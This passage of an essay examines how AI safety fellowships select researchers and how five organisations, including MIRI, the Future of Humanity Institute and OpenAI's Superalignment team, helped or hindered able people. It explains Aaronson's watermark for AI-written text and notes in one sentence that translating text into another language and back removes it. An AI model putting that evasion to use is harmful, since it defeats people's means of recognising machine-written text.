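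The main difficulty is sample size. Even a simple comparison needs about 140 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in AI safety employment from 65 to 80 percent, and the full method needs more. MATS had only 63 people on its waiting list in summer 2026, so researchers would have to combine data from several programmes or rounds. The result would apply to fellowships in general but not to any particular one.

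Rejected applicants can also reapply or train elsewhere. About 26 percent of applicants to MATS in summer 2026 had applied before, according to its *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026). If many near misses soon get into MATS or a rival, their careers will resemble those of admitted fellows even if fellowships are very effective. To account for this, researchers would need to record where the near misses trained.

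The method also measures the benefit only for people near the cut-off. A commenter who works with ML4Good, another training programme, would expect the best three of 15 participants to have more impact than the other 12 combined. MATS also finds it plausible that its top one to five fellows account for most of its impact. Thomas-Walters replied that such people are the most likely to succeed without a fellowship. That may be true of finding a job, but without a good mentor, a brilliant newcomer could waste two years on a bad problem. The study would help a funder decide whether to pay for ten more places, but it wouldn't show whether the programme is worthwhile for its best fellows.

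### A lottery among near-equals

Drawing lots would be more reliable than comparing scores. A programme would choose, say, 200 applicants it considered good enough, admit 100 at random and follow all 200. Random selection would make the two groups similar, even in qualities that no reviewer had noticed.

Kidd objected that mentors are volunteers and the best ones want to choose whom they work with. He also worried that slightly weaker fellows could waste scarce mentors' time when every round matters, and that the results would take 6 to 18 months to appear. Others thought it unfair that the strongest applicant might lose a draw. One commenter suggested giving the losers a certificate showing they had qualified.

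The objection about weaker fellows assumes that mentors can tell close candidates apart. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026) concludes that detailed ranking within the top fifth is "largely guesswork". A lottery could also leave mentors in control. Each mentor could name two people they would be equally happy to take, and a coin toss would decide between them. A mentor with a clear favourite could opt out. With 100 mentors taking part, one round would give 100 people selected and 100 not selected, enough to detect a difference of about 20 percentage points between the groups.

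Dutch medical schools have used both lotteries and selection to admit students. Wouters (2018), in *Effects of medical school selection on student motivation*, found that selection didn't produce better-motivated students than a lottery did. This finding is about medical students' motivation, not researchers' ability, but it is a reason to test whether a long selection process is worthwhile.

### How many of the best applicants get rejected

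Selection errors also matter to anyone who believes the field depends on exceptional people. Suppose that 10,000 people apply to a programme with 300 places, and the programme aims to admit the 100 who would later perform best.

Both application scores and later performance follow a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the average. Let *r* be the correlation between them, where 0 means that the score predicts nothing and 1 means that it predicts perfectly. Then

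score = *r* × performance + √(1 − *r*²) × chance

An applicant needs a score of at least 1.88 to be in the top 3 percent. The best 1 percent of performers average 2.67 on the performance scale. If *r* is 0.4, their average score is 0.4 × 2.67 = 1.07, well below the cut-off. Chance spreads their scores around that average with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.16) = 0.92, so to get in, a member of this group must score (1.88 − 1.07) ÷ 0.92, or about 0.9, standard deviations above the group's average. About 19 percent do, so the programme rejects about 81 of the 100 best applicants.

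If *r* is 0.6, the average score of the best 100 rises to 1.60 and the spread of chance falls to 0.8. They then need luck of only 0.35 standard deviations, so about 36 percent get in, though the programme still rejects most of them. The table shows how many get in if the programme also has more places.

| Places for 10,000 applicants | Correlation 0.4 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 19 | 36 |
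| 600 | 30 | 52 |
| 1,000 | 41 | 65 |

Selection is far better than choosing 300 people at random, which would admit only three of the best 100. But with the weaker test, a programme could more than triple its size and still miss most of the best 100.

The two correlations are realistic guesses. For three past rounds, MATS calculated that the application data could explain 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in mentors' ratings, which correspond to correlations of 0.28, 0.58 and 0.51. Each figure is based on only 55 to 67 fellows, and fitting several factors to so few people makes predictions look more accurate than they are. But MATS has ratings only for the people it admitted, who differ less from one another than the whole pool of applicants does, and this makes predictions look less accurate than they are.

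MATS (2026) found that, over three rounds, applicants' coding test scores predicted who got in but had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings. It recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it. That may be premature, because applicants who got in despite a poor score probably had other strengths that mentors valued, so the test might still identify people who would struggle.

Experienced researchers' judgement is uncertain too. Thomas-Walters describes a senior researcher who looked back at earlier ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers. The two who did best had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

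The calculation depends only on how people rank, so it doesn't matter whether the best person is twice or a hundred times as productive as the average. Very unequal output makes mistakes more serious but not more common. The result would be too pessimistic if exceptional people stand out much more clearly than the bell curve implies, as an Olympiad gold medallist might.

It also treats future performance as a fixed trait of each applicant, although performance depends partly on the mentor and the project. An applicant might be among the best 100 with one mentor and not with another, so supervision is part of finding talent as well as developing it.

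Finding more exceptional researchers therefore depends on institutions. Better work tests, longer trials and more reviewers would raise the correlation, while more mentors, managers and money would create more places. Sending good rejected applicants to other programmes would also help. If three programmes each accepted 3 percent and made unrelated mistakes, at a correlation of 0.4 they would admit 46 of the best 100 between them. In reality their mistakes overlap, because many programmes ask similar questions and applicants reuse their answers. A programme that assessed people differently, perhaps by giving them a paid week of research instead of another essay, would be more likely to find the exceptional applicants that MATS missed.

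## Five cases from AI safety organisations

Placement figures end when someone starts a job. The histories of a few organisations show what happened next to people whose ability hardly anyone doubted. Most of the evidence comes from people who worked there. They know details that outsiders don't, but they say less about how the managers and officials they disagreed with saw things.

### MIRI's theorists

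For years the Machine Intelligence Research Institute looked for a few unusually able people to work on alignment theory. When researchers and engineers didn't obviously fit its "unusual and constrained research niches", it often suggested that they apply to Redwood Research instead.

Its priorities have changed several times. The dates below come from MIRI's 2024 strategy update.

| Period | Main focus |
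|---|---|
| 2000 to about 2003 | Building smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible |
| From about 2003 | The alignment problem |
| About 2006 to 2012 | Building communities interested in existential risk and clear thinking |
| 2013 to 2016 | Agent foundations |
| 2017 to 2020 | Alignment research with much more engineering |
| 2021 to 2022 | Looking for a better plan and writing up its views |
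| From 2023 | Policy and public communication |

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals, make decisions and reason about itself. One result concerns programs that cooperate because each can prove that the other will. A person whose idea led to that result now considers agent foundations extremely enjoyable mathematics and philosophy, with little bearing on the AI systems companies are building.

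In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote that the research it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. MIRI kept its agent foundations team but didn't try to expand it. Some of the staff were then surprised by how impressive ChatGPT and GPT-4 were, and by how seriously politicians and the public took warnings about extinction. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) called public communication and policy change the new top priority. By December, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments worked together to suspend the most advanced AI research.

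People disagree about why the research fell short. Soares and Yudkowsky blame the difficulty of the problem. They think humanity should find a way to make people cleverer before attempting technical alignment. This is the extreme version of the argument for exceptional recruits. If they are right, the field needs people more able than anyone alive, so recruitment can't meet the need.

A commenter on the strategy update thought that too few people had tried to solve the central problem. The commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 had ever developed their own approach to it, and many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Physicists once spent decades looking for the ether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, because they all assumed it existed.

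Simple arithmetic supports the commenter. If each serious attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that 15 independent attempts all fail is 0.95¹⁵, or 46 percent. If shared assumptions mean that the 15 amount to only five independent attempts, the chance rises to 77 percent. Fifteen failures are therefore weak evidence that exceptional people can't solve the problem.

Others blame MIRI itself. A researcher it once supported thinks it made solid contributions but became something of an echo chamber, paid too little attention to earlier research and was poorly organised. One research associate joined in MIRI's early years hoping to do mathematics on decision theory, but found less of it than expected. The associate also had a job at Google, couldn't keep up with the many emails about saving the world, and left later that year. MIRI had not yet made mathematics its main focus, so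 the associate's experience may not reflect how the later team worked.

The change of direction wasn't unanimous either. A staff member called Lisa added a note to the strategy update saying that MIRI still had most to offer through research in the medium to long term. She wanted more people doing experiments, and more technical work that regulators could use.

MIRI's theorists had much of what Wentworth wants for his physicists, including years to work on hard problems and a community that cared about those problems. MIRI itself judged that this wasn't enough. But the same few people chose the recruits, the problems and the standard of success, so we can't tell from this case which of these was at fault. If the theory was irrelevant, more computing power, better administration or cleverer mathematicians wouldn't have helped much.

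### An eminent outsider at OpenAI

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, had spent most of his career on quantum computing when readers of his blog asked what it would take to get him to work on alignment. He replied that, more than money, he would need a technical question, even a small one, that he might be able to answer and could approach from an unusual angle. He said he had a terrible record of working on subjects just because he felt he should.

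Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, saw the exchange and asked Aaronson whether he was serious. In June 2022 Aaronson announced in *OpenAI!* that he was taking a year's leave to work there. He would work mostly from home in Texas and keep 30 percent of his time for his quantum computing centre and his students. He later extended the leave to two years.

Aaronson had known about the arguments for AI risk since about 2005, but couldn't see what anyone could usefully do about it. He changed his mind because models such as GPT-3 had made it possible to test ideas, and his former student Paul Christiano had laid the foundations of a mathematical theory. He also expected the work to follow on from his earlier research on which problems computers can solve efficiently. This was a much smaller change of field than a number theorist would have to make, which may be why flexible terms and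 an interesting problem were enough to recruit him.

His best-known contribution is a watermark for text written by AI, which he worked out within a few months of arriving. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, *p*, and then picks one at random. Aaronson's method replaces the random pick. A secret key and the preceding words determine a number *r* between 0 and 1 for each candidate, and the program chooses the word with the highest value of

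*r*^(1 ÷ *p*)

Suppose the model gives "big" a probability of 0.75 and "large" a probability of 0.25, and their *r* values are 0.6 and 0.9. The results are 0.6^1.33 = 0.51 for "big" and 0.9⁴ = 0.66 for "large", so the program writes "large". Over many sentences, the program still picks "big" 75 percent of the time, so readers notice no loss of quality. But somebody with the key can later work out the *r* values of the chosen words, which average one half in ordinary text and noticeably more in watermarked text.

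A colleague at OpenAI, Hendrik Kirchner, built and tested the system. The company's leaders decided not to use it, mainly because they feared customers would leave for a competitor without a watermark. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans* reports that almost 30 percent of users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark.

Google adopted a very similar method, and in August 2026 Aaronson reported in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* that Anthropic had begun using a descendant of his, apparently to comply with European rules. OpenAI, which had hired him, has suggested that it will follow. So almost four years after an exceptional recruit had a good idea, OpenAI still wasn't using it, and regulation seems to have done more to spread it than any improvement in how researchers work. Aaronson never published a paper on the method because the field had moved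 on by the time he sat down to write one, so a count of his publications would miss his best-known contribution to AI safety.

It is unclear how much the watermark helps with safety. Anyone can remove it by translating the text into French and back. Some of Aaronson's alignment colleagues told him they care much less about students cheating on essays than about preventing a superintelligence from wiping out humanity. He answers that the work raises the general question of whether people can mark an AI system so that its output is always recognisable.

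In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk he wrote up in December 2025, Aaronson asked what theoretical computer scientists can do for alignment. He admitted that after a few years he still had no "systematic answer", and said that almost all the field's progress had come from trying things out on real models.

When OpenAI's alignment team recruited Aaronson, it was most excited about debate. Computer scientists have proved that a weak but honest checker can, by asking the right questions, verify claims made by a far more powerful machine that it doesn't trust. The team hoped that such theorems would help people supervise AI systems cleverer than themselves. But the theorems apply only to claims already stated in exact mathematical form. Nobody knows how to state the claim that an AI will behave well in that form, and Aaronson suspects that working out how to do so is most of the problem.

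He has continued working on AI safety since he left OpenAI. Coefficient Giving gave him a three-year grant to build a group in Austin. He and an undergraduate, John Dunbar, have studied Christiano's question of whether there is always a short proof that a neural network never produces a certain bad output. They have worked out for which kinds of random network the question makes sense, but they haven't answered it.

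When he advertised places for doctoral students and postdocs, he also asked alignment researchers to send him problems for them to solve. He had written in a comment on an earlier post that requests to make an idea precise are "a dime a dozen", while precise conjectures that a theorist could try to prove are much rarer. His group could evidently use more talent, but it is also short of well-posed questions, which large salaries and better offices don't directly produce.

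Colbourn was partly right about people like Aaronson. Aaronson was an outsider who caught up quickly, had an original idea within months and was still working on alignment more than three years later. But he came more for a problem than for the money, and he hasn't found a way into the hardest part of the subject. He is also only one person, and OpenAI approached him because he had already shown some interest.

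### The Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 with initial funding for three years, and it lasted 19 years. Its members helped establish the study of existential risk, and several turned to AI safety and governance well before either was a recognised academic subject. Sandberg (2024) gives an insider's history in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, which he says is incomplete and biased.

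Members chose topics for their importance and paid little attention to academic prestige. They held very few planning meetings but many discussions of ideas, often around whiteboards. Sandberg frequently failed to reach his office in the morning because someone drew him into a conversation on the way. The institute tolerated eccentrics and tried to protect them from the university's bureaucracy. Its most successful administrators took part in the discussions and helped write papers.

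This left room for projects to change. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and the chapter on AI grew until it became a book of its own, *Superintelligence* (2014). A grant that required him to deliver the original book would have made that change harder.

In the early years the institute had only three paid researchers besides Bostrom, and they had to chase academic grants. Between November 2005 and July 2007 it still produced 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters, and five books. But Sandberg thinks a fair amount of this work may have satisfied funders and had less to do with the questions members thought most important. He concludes that long-term money with few restrictions on topic is more valuable than large sums.

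The institute offered less security than this might suggest. Most people started on contracts of two or three years, and Sandberg guesses that about 30 percent received an offer to extend. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute renews a far larger share of its investigators. Dismissing somebody from Oxford was practically impossible, so these contracts were in effect very long work trials, which let the institute take chances on unusual people and part with those who didn't fit. Its successes therefore owe something to selection as well as to the freedom it gave people.

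Money stopped being the Future of Humanity Institute's main problem after *Superintelligence* was published. Open Philanthropy gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 gift was the largest that Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute, had received up to that time. The institute had about 40 staff just before the pandemic.

Yet a large part of the £13.3 million remained unspent. The faculty had limited capacity to process appointments, and in 2020 it stopped the institute from hiring or raising money. If a researcher costs £100,000 a year, £13.3 million would pay one researcher for 133 years, or the whole institute at its largest for more than three.

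Smaller obstacles had also been accumulating. One administrator had to read and write 308 emails before the institute could start spending a small grant that both the funder and the university had already approved. The rules made it nearly impossible to appoint senior people from outside philosophy, and shut out candidates without a conventional academic career. These restrictions were serious because the institute's purpose was to combine disciplines.

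Lead researchers and many of the most promising juniors left during the freeze. *Looking back on the Future of Humanity Institute* mentions a proposal to rescue the institute by moving it to the Department of Physics. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, the institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds".

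Sandberg also blames the institute. Its members put too little effort into university politics and several times badly misjudged how colleagues elsewhere in Oxford would take what they said. They kept the informal habits of a small group for too long as the institute grew. The philosophy faculty may have had reasonable worries about running an organisation that had outgrown its administrators, even if the faculty's solution was a disaster for the people concerned.

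The institute's largest team, which worked on AI governance, left Oxford in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and became the Centre for the Governance of AI. According to Sandberg, it has had great success since. The move probably helped, since many of the same people were working on the same subject with different administrators. But the comparison is rough, because interest in AI governance was also growing fast, and a team that can raise enough money to leave is likely to be stronger than one that can't.

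One member doubted that copying the institute's structure would be enough to replicate it. This person thought its success depended on "the right (rare) people" and a particular intellectual culture, and that protecting such people from other constraints could then make a real difference. The first half of that explanation supports the case for exceptional recruits. The institute's last four years are better evidence for the importance of research conditions, because its host wouldn't let it hire even though talented people wanted to work there and it had the money to pay them.

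The closure did more harm to Oxford than to AI safety, because former members took their ideas to other organisations. Göttingen's physicists once did the same, in far harsher circumstances. Nobody has estimated how much work the field lost while the members waited for permission to hire or looked for new jobs.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team to work out how people could control AI systems much cleverer than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led it with Leike, and Aaronson was a member. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then.

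The last part of that promise fixed the amount of computing power, so the team's share would shrink as OpenAI bought more chips. If OpenAI's total had tripled, for example, the pledge would have fallen to less than 7 percent of it. The promise also didn't give the team its own chips, so the team still had to ask for them, in competition with people who were building products.

Press reports in May 2024 said that OpenAI had turned down the team's requests and never given it anything close to its 20 percent. Leike wrote when he resigned that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. These two accounts, both from the researchers' side, are decent evidence of a shortage, but they don't establish its size.

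The team's best-known paper introduced an experiment in which a weak model supervises the training of a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems that surpass them. The researchers found that the stronger model could learn to outperform its supervisor, though it usually did worse than if it had been trained on correct answers.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI split the team up and merged it into others. Aaronson's *Openness on OpenAI* says Leike's departure came as a shock. Six months before the resignations, Sutskever and other board members had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. After that dispute, the team might have broken up even with all the computing power it wanted.

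Aaronson didn't think OpenAI's managers had been cynical. In two years there, he never saw people laugh at anyone for taking safety seriously. The employees he met seemed sincere, though he says he mostly met those who worked on safety. He thought it fair to ask whether good intentions can survive bad incentives. Someone else who worked at OpenAI says in *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* that safety work was so divided up that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or whether it had kept its promises.

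Few AI safety teams have started with better-known researchers than the Superalignment team. The company it worked in had enormous resources, but the team struggled because other people controlled them. In the study of laboratory accidents, scientists soon recovered from losing equipment that money could replace, but the Superalignment team couldn't simply buy its own chips. A more useful pledge would set an amount for each year, specify who decides when requests conflict, and let somebody outside the company check the figures.

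Some of the research continued at Anthropic. Leike moved there, as did Kirchner, who had tested Aaronson's watermark. Kirchner worked on Anthropic's recent experiments with automated researchers, which address the same question of how a weak model can supervise a strong one. Well-known researchers can often take their work to a rival when an employer lets them down, but a junior researcher whose team disappears may find that much harder. A count of who stayed in the field would therefore understate the damage.

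### The UK AI Security Institute

A government institute could avoid some of these conflicts because it has no AI products to sell. The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, sometimes before their release, which gives its staff access that university researchers rarely have. It pays technical staff more than civil servants usually earn, though it can't match the AI companies. Its access to models is less secure than its budget because it depends on those companies' cooperation.

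The institute has attracted people with strong records. Geoffrey Irving, whom Aaronson thanks for guidance on applying complexity theory to AI safety, became its chief scientist. Jade Leung, who had worked on AI governance at the Future of Humanity Institute, became its chief technology officer. Their appointments suggest that some leading researchers will accept less than a company would pay if the work and the access are good enough, though they don't prove that public service can compete for talent in general.

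Its Alignment Project, the pooled fund of more than £27 million described earlier, tries to improve conditions outside government too, by paying for research by people who don't work at the institute. The fund could pay for 54 projects at £500,000 each, or for seven of Colbourn's fellows for one year, at an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound.

Aaronson gave his talk on theory at the institute's alignment workshop in October 2025 and asked for both recruits and research problems. Bringing theorists together with people who test real models is a sensible response to his shortage of good questions, and it costs far less than a fellowship for a Fields medallist. It is still unclear whether this leads to useful research, because a theoretical project may take several years and the fund is new.

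The institute could build a comparison group, which the other four cases lack, by tracking applicants who narrowly missed a grant. Its case doesn't yet support either side, but it deserves attention because the institute is trying to provide model access, money and contact between disciplines together.

### How far the cases go

A single well-documented case is enough to show that surroundings can stop even very able people from succeeding, and the Future of Humanity Institute's hiring freeze is probably the clearest. However good its members were at philosophy, they could not have signed a contract that the faculty refused to approve.

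Five examples can't show how often this happens. These organisations are famous partly because their histories are dramatic, and researchers who lose a good job have more reason to write about it than those who find a way round a slow administrator. Few people publish histories of comfortable, well-funded institutes that produced nothing important.

The five cases are also not independent. Leike worked on AI safety at the Future of Humanity Institute, recruited Aaronson and then led the Superalignment team. Christiano helped start OpenAI's safety group and later advised Aaronson, who was new to the field. A few people with similar views could have had similar trouble with several employers, and their experiences might not be typical.

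To measure how often organisations lose good research to blocked hires, delayed grants or refused computing requests, researchers would need a list of every AI safety organisation that existed in, say, 2020, including the obscure ones. They would then record which organisations had met these obstacles and compare what they all produced afterwards. If three out of 100 had lost good research this way, funders could treat each as an unfortunate exception. If 40 had, funders would have reason to fix hosting arrangements and computing budgets before paying for another round of recruitment.
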